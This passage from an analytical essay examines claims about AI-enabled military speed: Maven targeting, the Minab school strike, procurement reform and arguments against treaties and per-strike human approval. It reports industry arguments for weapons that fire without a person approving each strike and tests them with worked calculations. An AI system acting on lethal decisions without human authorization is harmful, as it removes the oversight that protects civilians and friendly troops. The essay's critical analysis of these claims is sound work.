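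Sankar's figure of 30 attempts is a company executive's estimate, with no published log of the plans or definition of an attempt. It also fits poorly with Sankar's other claim, that planning took a fraction of the usual time. If software makes each draft 30 times faster and the staff writes 30 drafts, planning takes as long as before. The benefit is then a better plan, which may well be worth more than an early one. Sankar also described the benefit this way, saying the result is more refined and more accurate.

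### One fast step in a slow chain

A simple calculation helps explain how a step can become 100 times faster while the war around it speeds up much less. Suppose it takes 60 minutes to get from detecting a target to striking it, and analysts need 40 of those minutes to work out what they are looking at. Software then makes the analysis 100 times faster, so it takes 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds. The other steps still take 20 minutes. The whole kill chain now takes

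20 + 40/100 = 20.4 minutes,

which is about a threefold gain (60/20.4 ≈ 2.9). Even instant analysis would only bring the total down to 20 minutes. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law: the part of a process that stays slow limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

Which step to speed up next depends on how the remaining 20 minutes are divided. If a commander's approval takes two of them and getting a weapon to the target takes 15, removing the approval would cut the total from 20.4 minutes to 18.4, or about a tenth. Halving the weapon's travel time would save more than a third. Travel can take even longer in practice, since a Tomahawk cruise missile flies at about 880 kilometers an hour and needs over half an hour to cover 500 kilometers. Approval can take up a larger share of the time when a ship is under missile attack. If the whole chain lasts 30 seconds and human approval takes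 ten, removing that step would save a third of the time, which could decide whether the ship survives.

Stanley has described something similar from Maven's early years. The program began in 2017 with the idea that giving troops AI would be enough. The models could recognize cars and people, but according to Pirate Wires, the military couldn't use the results in processes that involved whiteboards, PowerPoint, paper and email, and Stanley's team concluded that the real issue was workflow. In Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), Sankar similarly called targeting a "very bureaucratic" process. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that once targeting speeds up, artillery units will quickly run out of ammunition unless resupply gets faster too.

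Faster analysis increases the volume of targets processed more than it shortens the time each strike takes. In the example, the same analysts could process 100 times as many targets, but each strike would still take 20 minutes. The Iran counts measure volume. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but planners may have chosen a given target months or years before.

A large number of targets puts pressure on the people who check them. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence. For fixed targets, though, the time available depends largely on staffing. Reviewing 1,000 targets for an hour each would take 125 people one eight-hour shift. A military that once used 2,000 people for targeting could presumably assign that many.

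Palantir representatives told the defense publication Janes in May 2026 that parts of the company's software can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon (Rozouvan, 2026, *Special Report*). In one example, the software sent a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on using a phone or tablet. Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defense lead, said that a human stays in the loop and that the customer decides how far to automate, within the law.

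The Janes account gives the seller's description of what the product can do. It doesn't establish that American forces used it this way in Iran, where Cooper said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) also describes the idea that AI had removed humans from the loop as a misunderstanding. Neither statement indicates how long a typical review lasted.

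### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Klare puts it at more than 170 people. The Trump administration at first blamed Iran. At least one American missile struck the school, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes Bloomberg reporting. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility.

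Old information played a large part. The Defense Intelligence Agency labeled the school as a target and passed the label to Central Command, according to New York Times reporting summarized by Gizmodo. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note, but commanders never saw it because the tool that held it wasn't connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites the Los Angeles Times for this account and adds that the images in use were seven years old. Albergotti points out that a simple internet search could have turned up the school.

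Whether AI contributed is still unknown. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blame human intelligence work. They say the compound would have been a deliberate target, selected in advance, and probably came from a list the military had compiled over decades. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Klare cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but describes AI's role as unclear. These accounts could each be partly right, since software can rank a target that people mislabeled years earlier.

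It is also unclear whether anyone carried out an optional check of the underlying intelligence, or whether the pace of the first day shortened the reviews. The Pentagon's investigation could settle some of this, but its findings were still unpublished in late November. Members of Congress had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN also reported a delay in a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

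The Minab strike doesn't prove that an AI chose a school or that machine-speed targeting is safe. The known failure was a database entry that the military had years to correct. The database dates from the 1980s, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can make this kind of error happen faster. Since the strike, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes so that Maven can flag inconsistent intelligence. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven still can't correct the official databases.

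### Weeks of adaptation, meters of ground

The war in Ukraine has produced some measurements of adaptation speed. The best-known case is Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that the shell hit about 70 percent of its targets when Ukraine first used it and 6 percent after six weeks, because Russia had adjusted its jamming. In May 2024, the Washington Post cited confidential Ukrainian assessments showing that the rate had fallen below 10 percent over months. The two accounts differ on the pace, but in both the decline took weeks or months.

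Drones have gone through similar cycles. Jamming made radio-controlled drones less reliable, so Russian units began using fiber-optic ones in quantity during 2024, and Ukrainian units followed some months later. People drive this cycle, as when a soldier reports that a drone keeps losing its signal, an engineer tries another frequency or a cable, and a workshop builds the new version. Software can shorten some of these steps. In his May testimony, Stanley praised Ukraine's ability to find battlefield problems and deploy solutions at "the speed of warfare", which in this case depends on how fast engineers and workshops can work.

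The front in Ukraine has moved very slowly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in June 2025 that Russian forces were advancing about 50 meters a day in the Kharkiv area. An army whose drones find and hit vehicles within minutes can still spend months taking a village. Drones are part of the reason, because they make it easy to spot troops and vehicles gathering for an attack.

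This stalemate is consistent with premise 2. Neither side gains a lasting advantage because both adapt quickly, and a side that stopped adapting for six months would probably lose most of the use of its guided weapons. The premise is more convincing for speed of adaptation than for any other kind of speed in combat. But a six-week adaptation cycle leaves ample time for a person to approve each strike.

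### Does the slower side lose?

The best historical evidence that speed can decide a war is the German campaign in France in 1940. German troops crossed the Meuse river at Sedan on May 13 and reached the English Channel a week later, while French headquarters issued orders for situations that had already changed. France had a large, well-equipped army but surrendered within six weeks. German commanders achieved this decision speed with radios and permission to act on their own judgment. A year later the same army advanced even farther into the Soviet Union and surrounded whole Soviet armies, but Germany lost the war. The Soviet Union had more room to retreat, more people, more factories and time to learn.

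Speed can also reduce accuracy. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after takeoff, killing 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly shown the plane climbing, while crew members under pressure reported that it was descending toward them. Advocates of automation can fairly cite this case, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. In the British case, the system had misidentified the plane as a missile.

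*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said the men in the vehicle were farm laborers on their way home. Two died and Barakat lost an arm, but the US military rejected the claim. Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017. The number of strikes it assisted there is classified, so the study can't show that it increased harm either.

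The Iran war is the most direct test of premise 2, because one side had a clear advantage in targeting speed. Cooper said the United States achieved its military objectives in under forty days by degrading Iran's ability to project power, and a slower campaign might have destroyed less. Yet almost nine months after the war began, Iran, the slower side, had suffered enormous damage but had not lost. O'Connor reports that it was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Stanley, who had told Congress in May that Epic Fury was proving the power of AI-enabled warfare, acknowledged in September that the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars last. In Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, he said the department was very good at tactical uses of data but was still working out how to supply a fight of 90,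 120 or 180 days.

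## The argument for faster procurement

The companies' case for faster procurement is largely about the contracts and factories needed to supply a war for 180 days. Machine-speed battles play a smaller part in it than in the slogans.

### From the kill chain to the "cash chain"

In June 2023, thirteen technology executives and investors wrote an open letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. The signers included Schimpf of Anduril, Stephens of Founders Fund, and representatives of Palantir, General Catalyst and Lux Capital. They argued that American companies already had the technology the armed forces needed, but the Pentagon was failing to buy it in quantity. They highlighted four recommendations from a commission at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank:

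- Give the Defense Innovation Unit more staff and resources.
- Open more small-business research grants to companies with venture capital backing, and draw on private capital for pilot projects.
- Spend over $20 billion more on finished products, and apply the government's cost accounting standards only above $100 million.
- Pilot a $250 million fund to help products that do well in military exercises get across the valley of death.

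All four would help firms like the signers' own, and none depends on how quickly a future battle unfolds. The signers saw urgency in the competition with other countries to adopt technology first. Federal News Network doubted that the letter would change much soon.

Sankar of Palantir made a broader case to the House Armed Services Committee the following year. In *Statement by Shyam Sankar* (2024), he declared that "speed has a quality all its own", a play on an old saying about quantity. By speed he meant how quickly a country can develop, buy and field technology. He complained that the two-year budget cycle was too slow for troops and most young companies.

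Sankar wanted the Pentagon to buy existing commercial products instead of building its own, use every quick contracting method it already had, and put software into use early. He said none of this required a new process. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, units got Palantir's software through urgent-needs requests, which bypass normal planning. Sankar doubted the company would have survived without them.

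Sankar tied procurement to combat most directly in *The Defense Reformation*, a set of 18 theses modeled on Martin Luther's. He published it in October 2024 and attached it to his testimony the following January. In *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, Sankar (2025) wrote, "We must invest in closing the Cash Chain to close the Kill Chain." He called the budget process a "fiscal OODA loop", after Boyd's decision loop, and wanted the Pentagon to be able to move money within two months instead of two years.

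The two chains work differently. A kill chain has to run again for every target, within minutes, while the money for a radar or a data link has to arrive only once, before the fighting. A missing data link can break a kill chain, which is a reason to have the money in time, but a slow, well-planned budget could also achieve that. The two-month target makes more sense for needs that nobody can foresee, which are the subject of Sankar's last thesis. He argued there that how easily an army can change its software will determine how fast it gets around the loop.

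When Brose of Anduril testified to a House committee on China in December 2024, he focused on production and hardly mentioned reaction time. In *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, Brose (2024) predicted a war of "production, attrition, and regeneration" and said the United States might be ready for day one but not for day 30 or day 300. Like Schimpf, he cited war games in which critical munitions run out within about a week. He proposed designing weapons that ordinary factories can make. Anduril planned to form one test vehicle's airframe with a process used to make fiberglass bathtubs.

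Brose valued autonomy partly because it makes weapons cheaper to produce. Software that combines readings from many cheap sensors can replace one expensive radar and needs fewer trained operators. He compared the JASSM-ER, a cruise missile with a full production rate of 525 a year at $1.35 million each, with a Tesla factory that makes four to five thousand cars a week at $37,000 each. The comparison favors Tesla because it sells to millions of drivers, while a missile maker builds only what governments order. Bigger and steadier orders might raise missile output even without a new design.

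By November 2026, Gary Steele of Shield AI was also arguing that autonomy shortens development. He expects the company's X-BAT jet to go from conception to first flight in under two years, Osmonbekov reported, because a test flight without a pilot doesn't risk anyone's life. This reason is sensible and applies particularly to uncrewed aircraft. The article compares his estimate with the F-35, which started development in 2001 and flew in 2011. But the aircraft that flew in 2011 was the first production model, and a test version had flown in 2006. Much work also remains after a first flight before a squadron is ready for combat.

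### Where the twelve years go

The best evidence for the companies' complaint comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programs, together worth more than $2.4 trillion. GAO found that the average time major programs take to deliver a capability had risen to just over 12 years.

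The count runs from the start of a program to "initial operational capability", when some units have a minimum usable version and can operate and maintain it. Of the 75 major programs, 43 had reached that point, after an average of 132 months. Another 17 had not but expected to take 149 months on average, and the remaining 15 had no date or a classified one. Only the unfinished group exceeds 12 years, so the headline figure seems to be a forecast. Averaging all 60 programs with known dates gives

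(43 × 132 + 17 × 149) / 60 ≈ 137 months,

or about 11.4 years. That hardly weakens the complaint, and GAO expects the forecast to get worse. It leaves out six programs that are setting new dates, mostly after long delays. Eight others have postponed tests or production decisions without moving their final date, which GAO considers unrealistic. The clock also starts only when a program does, so the full time from stating a need is longer still.

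However, GAO's 12-year average covers only major programs, which generally have to cost more than $1 billion to develop or $4.5 billion to buy. Many of these are submarines, aircraft carriers, nuclear missiles and satellites, and few of the things that startups sell would qualify. The average therefore doesn't measure how long the Pentagon takes to buy a small drone or a planning tool.

GAO agrees with the companies that the Pentagon sets requirements too early, then spends years building to an outdated list. It recommends starting with a basic version that troops can use, then improving it in cycles, much as Sankar does. But program offices also attributed their delays to immature technology, software faults and poor test results, which faster contracting doesn't fix.

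The Pentagon's own fast route offers a test of the argument for faster procurement. Since the 2010s, its "middle tier" for acquisition has let programs skip many of the usual steps if they can produce a prototype or field a system within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 such programs began with technology that was not ready. Eight of those 18 are still on the route, and seven of the eight have yet to get the technology working well enough. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter began with proven technology and reached full-rate production within five years. The Army's augmented-reality headset has also used the fast route, but GAO found in a separate review of waste that three acquisition efforts over eight years had still not delivered an operational capability.

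Haste can also cause delay. The Navy began building the Constellation frigate before the design was complete, the design kept changing, and construction stalled. In November 2025 the Navy cut the program from 20 ships to two. GAO's evidence strongly supports the claim that the United States buys major weapons too slowly, but gives less support to the idea that signing contracts sooner would fix this.

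### Does a fast war need fast contracts?

Older machine-speed weapons weaken the argument that fast combat requires fast procurement. The Pentagon bought the Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis under McNamara's slow budget system, yet they could react within seconds because engineers had designed them to. A country can take its time preparing for very fast combat if the threat is known and changes slowly.

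Short adaptation cycles support the companies much better. Suppose a guided weapon works for six weeks before the enemy learns to jam it, roughly the pace that Patt described for the Excalibur shell in Ukraine. Its makers then need *r* weeks to field a fix, and the cycle starts again. The weapon works for a share of the time equal to

6 / (6 + *r*).

If every fix waits two years for funding, the weapon works about 5 percent of the time. The share rises to 40 percent with Sankar's target of two months, or about nine weeks, and to 75 percent if engineers can send out an update within two weeks. These percentages are only illustrative, because real weapons fail gradually and enemies don't wait for a fix before planning their next countermeasure. But the gain from cutting the wait from years to weeks is large under almost any assumptions.

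The same calculation also shows the limits of faster contracting. A two-week turnaround leaves no time to request money and hold a competition for each fix, so the army needs a contract that already covers changes, some money it can move freely, and access to the code. That is an argument for flexible support contracts for weapons already in service, and it supports Sankar's appeal for budget flexibility quite well. It has much less bearing on how quickly the Pentagon should start new programs, and almost none on submarines.

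Brose's argument from attrition doesn't depend on fast battles or short cycles. If a war lasts 300 days and the munitions run out in the first week, the factories have to be running before the war starts. Governments can suspend slow rules in an emergency, as the urgent-needs requests in Iraq and Afghanistan showed. Brose would reply that after Ukraine used up American stocks of the Stinger missile, its makers needed an estimated two to three years to deliver replacements, even though they brought workers out of retirement. He is right that emergency powers can't produce trained workers or spare machines overnight. But a country can prepare for this by placing large orders early, under otherwise ordinary contracts.

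### Objections on testing, competition and price

The companies describe testing as delay more often than they do any other check. Brose told Congress that the government makes production problems worse through "slow, onerous verification, certification, and testing burdens". Many middle-tier programs moved ahead before their technology worked, which is a good reason to worry about loosening those rules. If a fault in an autonomous weapon is discovered late, it could kill civilians or friendly troops.

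Sankar answers that early use is a better test than a laboratory can offer. His "field-to-learn" approach puts software into large military exercises, where engineers work alongside troops and fix whatever breaks. The war in Ukraine partly supports him, since a shell that passed every trial at home can still fail against Russian jamming. But the method works best where mistakes do little harm, as when a planner notices a wrong bridge limit in a draft and corrects it. A drone strike on the wrong truck can't be undone. Exercises are also much safer than combat as a place to learn, but the distinction between the two has become less clear. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) reports that Hegseth suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible.

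Critics of the companies' promises on competition point to the companies' own acquisitions. In *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Mullins (2026) counts nine companies that Anduril has bought since 2017 and seven that Palantir has bought since 2013. Mullins, who advised the deputy defense secretary under President Biden, notes that the older contractors likewise defended their mergers in the 1980s and 1990s by saying they needed to broaden what they could offer. Osmonbekov reported that Tyler Sweatt of Second Front Systems expected "a tranche of deals" among defense startups within six months.

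Data-platform firms also limit competition by making it hard for customers to leave. In *The War Over Defense Tech*, an essay in the New York Review of Books, Glickman (2025) points out that Palantir hosts its own closed code and that switching to another system is costly once an agency has built its work around Palantir's. Glickman quotes Eric Robinson, a former Army officer, who recalled that in the 2010s Palantir recoded the data users entered so that they could not export it.

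Sankar told Congress in 2024 that the Pentagon often puts avoiding lock-in above everything else, and that this keeps troops from getting the tools they need. He has called the related fear that companies would turn off their products when a war starts "a tired excuse." He argues that the government can write contracts that guarantee continued service and flexibility, and that older contractors are the ones that have tried to own the government's data. He also wants military services and program offices to compete with one another by backing rival products, even if this looks like duplication. That competition would be a safeguard if the Pentagon kept paying for at least two products, but would do little if every office chose Palantir.

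A contract also protects the buyer only if competent people write and enforce it, and Mullins thinks the government has too few of them. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration and Congress simplified the rules and told the Pentagon to prefer commercial products, while the acquisition workforce shrank by half. Mullins argues that today's reformers want to repeat this experiment, with fewer officials left to manage more complicated contracts. GAO found that most programs had workforce problems in the past year and were not replacing the staff who had left. Sankar said in Defense One's *Eighteen ways Palantir wants the Pentagon to change* (2024) that AI could replace workers and processes that slow adoption. Software may well speed up the paperwork, but officials judging a company's claims will still need to understand the product without relying on the company.

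The two sides disagree on price because they disagree about who should carry the risk. Sankar, like Schimpf, objects that cost-plus contracts reward delay. His favorite counterexample is SpaceX, which he says spent $400 million developing a rocket that NASA had expected to cost $4 billion. SpaceX is impressive evidence that a company can develop hardware cheaply with the right incentives, but it could also sell launches to commercial satellite owners, and nobody outside government will buy an autonomous fighter jet. Sankar concedes that cost-plus may be the right way to buy an aircraft carrier.

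Mullins replies that past attempts to rely on fixed prices for new technology led to higher costs and longer delays, and still left the government with the risk. The Air Force's KC-46 tanker only partly fits this account, because its fixed price helped protect the government's budget but didn't prevent delays. Boeing signed the development contract in 2011 and absorbed much of the extra cost, losing billions of dollars. The Air Force didn't declare the plane ready for initial use until October 2024.

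Mullins argues more convincingly that officials have difficulty telling a fair price from an inflated one, because sellers of commercial products usually don't have to show the government their costs. This is a bigger problem when the Pentagon is the main customer than when many private customers pay the same price, as they do for office software. Constant updates also cost money. "If you want daily software upgrades, you gotta pay software margins," Glickman quotes a private equity manager as saying at a defense summit.

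Despite this criticism, Mullins agrees that the military needs a faster procurement process. The disagreement is mostly about whether the Pentagon should remove rules or hire people who can apply them quickly. GAO's evidence suggests that fewer early requirements and more skilled staff would both help.

### What the Pentagon adopted

The Biden administration made the first large attempt to buy drones at the speed the companies wanted. In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had received hundreds, according to press reports, and some of the chosen systems had proved unreliable or too expensive to buy in bulk. Replicator was far quicker than a 12-year program but fell far short of its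 target. Senior officials had backed it personally, so indifference at the top can't have been the main obstacle, and reliable drones were also hard to produce in quantity.

The Trump administration then changed the general rules. An executive order in April 2025 directed the Pentagon to reform acquisition with an emphasis on speed and flexibility. Hegseth followed with three memos and a speech to industry that November. "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle," he said, as quoted by Sankar in *War Footing*. He abolished the old requirements process and created "portfolio acquisition executives", each of whom is responsible for a group of programs and can act without months of approvals. Key program leaders are to stay at least four years so that they are still in their jobs when their decisions have consequences.

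The Pentagon's strategy document from the same month also proposes exploring a new route for building, testing and delivering entire kill chains from commercial products within 24 months of a request from commanders. That would be much faster than 12 years, but it is still about 17 of the six-week cycles in the Excalibur example. Congress included several similar reforms in its defense act for fiscal 2026, including a stronger emphasis on commercial products. It is too early to judge the results, since most of GAO's July figures describe programs that began long before the new rules.

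Much more money for drones may follow. The administration's 2027 budget request includes about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to Replicator, up from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts. If the group's budget grew nearly 240-fold that quickly, it would have trouble spending the money well.

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Such commands normally direct operations and leave most buying to the Army, Navy and Air Force. The new one is to have its own budget and acquisition powers and will work on autonomous and robotic systems across all the services, according to *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026).

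Hegseth argued more from the need to adapt than from the pace of combat. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he took from Ukraine the lesson that a military needs a system built to adapt, and that he said the Pentagon would "fuse procurement with operations at scale". The mission statement in a later memo also mentions adaptation and winning "the cost exchange" (destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones), but not machine speed.

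The internal Pentagon memo of November 30 on the Autonomous Warfare Command requires the Pentagon to discuss acquisition powers with Congress by December 31, nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and have the command in initial operation by October 1, 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon could therefore proceed, at least in part, without new legislation.

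Putting buyers and fighters in one command would shorten the path from a soldier's complaint to an engineer's fix, where faster procurement helps most. The same organization would also state the need, choose the product and judge whether it works. A former Pentagon official told Turse to "expect a fiasco financially", and Gabe Murphy of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense said the command's purpose was to cut out oversight that autonomous systems badly need.

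Sankar has defended this kind of combined authority with the example of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the Navy's nuclear submarine force and, by Sankar's account, sometimes had to send requests to himself. But Rickover used that authority to impose strict safety standards, so his example is a better argument for clear responsibility than for lighter checks.

### Industry's part in the reforms

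The reforms resemble what the companies asked for, and Sankar welcomed them. He was in the audience for Hegseth's November speech and wrote afterward that "the Defense Reformation is happening", using the title of his own theses. Neither the resemblance nor his approval shows that he or the companies brought the reforms about.

Officials had wanted many of the same changes for years. Congress established a preference for commercial products in 1994, and a September 2020 Pentagon directive called for delivering performance "at the speed of relevance". Senator Roger Wicker, now chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, opened his own paper on reform with a quotation from Rickover and complained of bloat and bureaucracy. Sankar praised Wicker's paper and bill in his January 2025 testimony, so similar ideas were circulating in Congress and industry.

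Influence has also run from government to industry. When Sankar asked Congress in 2024 to make budgets more flexible, he cited the numbered recommendations of a commission that Congress had set up. A few weeks after Hicks set a timeline of 18 to 24 months for Replicator, Schimpf promised cheap autonomous systems within the same period. Hegseth didn't copy all of industry's arguments. His November speech listed lock-in to a single vendor among the Pentagon's failings as a customer, whereas Sankar had told Congress that the Pentagon went too far to avoid lock-in.

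Stronger evidence would be a company's wording in a rule, an official who credits a company's advice, or a decision that a company forced. Palantir forced such a decision in an older case. It sued the Army in 2016 for planning to develop a new intelligence system without properly considering commercial products, and won. The court ordered the Army to consider them, and in 2019 the Army chose Palantir for the system. The lawsuit made the Army follow a preference for commercial products that Palantir hadn't created.

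The evidence that industry influenced the recent reforms is mostly about access. The Army's under secretary, Michael Obadal, is a former senior director at Anduril, as Glickman notes. Emile Ayoub, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that industry had become influential in national security policy and that leading AI companies presented too much regulation as a security liability. Industry influence on the reforms is therefore likely, but Obadal's appointment doesn't show who proposed any particular rule, and an administration that already favored deregulation may have hired people who agreed with it.

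Project Meridian gives industry a formal role in working out which technologies and domains the United States must dominate in future wars. Hegseth announced it on the same day as the new command. Emil Michael oversees it for the Pentagon, and its co-directors are Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey of Anduril and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House. According to Turse, the four-paragraph document that authorizes the project lists artificial intelligence, autonomy and robotics among its priorities. Musk's and Luckey's companies sell in those fields, so both men will advise the Pentagon on future demand for the kinds of products their companies make.

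## The argument for fewer limits on autonomy

People who want fewer limits on autonomy may be objecting to any of three things: a treaty that bans or restricts autonomous weapons, a rule that a person must approve each strike, or a supplier's restrictions on how the military uses its AI. Someone can hold one of these objections without the others. For example, a general could want a person to approve every strike and still refuse to let a software company impose that rule by contract. Speed is the main reason for dropping the approval rule, but it plays a much smaller part in the arguments against treaties and supplier restrictions.

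### Against a treaty or ban

The best-known industry case against a ban is *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III* (2025), a TED talk by Anduril co-founder Luckey. He began with an imagined Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States runs out of precision munitions in eight days. He then described the same war with AI weapons, in which drones launch within seconds and AI-piloted fighters respond "faster than any human possibly could".

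Afterward the interviewer, Bilawal Sidhu, asked about people who think nobody should build killer robots. "I love killer robots," Luckey answered, and he defended them without mentioning speed. He said that for thousands of years people have built weapons that act on their own, from pit traps to anti-ship mines, and that the Navy's Aegis ships can already fire by themselves. He argued that large wars would involve too many machines for each to have a human operator, and that an enemy could disable remotely piloted weapons by jamming them. He also said there was "no moral high ground" in refusing to use AI when it could help a mine distinguish a school bus from Russian armor.

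The mine is a good argument for putting AI into a weapon that nobody controls once it is in place. It is a much weaker argument for putting AI into a drone whose pilot is watching the road, because there the software would replace a person and not a pressure plate. Thubron reports in *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives* that Luckey used the phrase again on Fox News Sunday in December 2025, when he said that life-and-death decisions were too morally fraught "to not apply the best technology available". Few critics would defend inferior technology, but they disagree about whether software alone or software with a person checking it is the inferior option in a particular place.

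Luckey's examples of older weapons are a good argument against banning every weapon that fits the wide definition of autonomous, because that would ban the Phalanx. But the main proposals are narrower. Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence* recounts that in October 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly asked for specific prohibitions and restrictions. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the others. A navy could keep its missile defenses under those rules.

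The other argument against a treaty is that rivals won't keep it. Luckey said in the talk that if the United States doesn't lead, authoritarian regimes will, and they won't share its ethical concerns. Alex Karp of Palantir argued in a 2023 New York Times op-ed that adversaries would not pause for debates about whether to build such weapons. Opinio Juris' *Demonstrating the Future of War* (2025) objects that startups use this rivalry to present military AI as a moral duty. Still, the worry about cheating is reasonable, regardless of how fast the drones are. A software update might be enough to turn a drone that waits for approval into one that doesn't, and inspectors couldn't detect that change by counting drones the way they count missiles.

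No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons yet, although the general laws of war apply to them. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules. Experts have two years to write a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even if the experts finish on time, the rules won't be ready before late 2028, and both countries could then decline to be bound by them.

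### Against approving every strike

Executives who argue against requiring approval for each strike usually cite speed. In October 2024, TechCrunch reported a hypothetical from Joe Lonsdale of the venture firm 8VC in which China has embraced AI weapons while an American must press a button every time a weapon fires. Lonsdale thought a rigid rule written by a staffer with no experience of such a fight could cause the US to lose the battle. He described a dial with several settings for dividing tasks between soldier and machine, rather than full autonomy everywhere, and said elected officials, not companies, should set the policy.

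Michael Hiatt, the technology chief of Epirus, which sells directed-energy weapons against drones, made a similar case in September 2026. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that Hiatt considers trust in a system crucial when a threat leaves only seconds to respond. Hiatt expects people to be in the loop at first, but eventually to start the process and then stay out of it. Like Brian Schimpf and Christian Brose of Anduril, he was talking about air defense.

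Other companies have promised that a person will stay in control. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, said in September 2024 that American weapons would never be fully autonomous. "Congress doesn't want that," he told TechCrunch. "No one wants that." Five days later Luckey questioned the arguments against such weapons, according to *Silicon Valley Is Debating If AI Weapons Should Be Allowed To Decide*, Slashdot's repost of the TechCrunch report. An Anduril spokesperson then said Luckey didn't mean that robots should kill people on their own.

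These assurances offer different amounts of human control. Tseng predicted what Congress and the public would accept, which isn't a limit built into Shield AI's software. Luckey has said that all Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch" that lets a person take over, according to Mind Matters (2025). That puts a human on the loop, but the switch helps only if the radio link works and someone has time to use it. Palantir's Polly Scully said that a human stays in the loop but also that the customer decides how far to automate, in which case the military's rules matter more than the company's promise.

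The argument for removing approval has three steps:

1. Enemy weapons act faster than people can.
2. Waiting for a person to approve each shot is therefore a fatal delay.
3. So approval must move earlier, before the attack begins, or go altogether.

When the commander knows roughly what the weapon will attack, as with a Phalanx, moving approval earlier is much less drastic than dropping it. The difference shrinks when an army sends out drones to attack whatever looks hostile.

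Whether approval is a fatal delay depends on more than human reaction time. Suppose a defense has *T* seconds before it must fire, the machine's own steps take *m* seconds, and a person needs *h* seconds to approve a shot. If *n* targets arrive together and *k* people share the work evenly, they can approve every shot only when

*m* + *nh*/*k* ≤ *T*.

Advocates emphasize removing people, which reduces *h* to zero. But a commander can also add approvers, detect the attack sooner, or let one person approve a group of targets at once. If fifty attack drones are ten minutes away and each approval takes ten seconds, one person would need more than eight minutes to approve every target, leaving little time for the interceptors to fly. Two people splitting the targets would need just over four minutes.

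The first step is also less certain than it sounds. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, states that no one has fielded a drone that does everything by itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike. They think Russia's V2U has come closest. Later they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, and they urge the United States to start experimenting now. The two claims about fielding are hard to reconcile. Their best evidence for more autonomy is that sending out one small attack drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander.

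### What Directive 3000.09 requires

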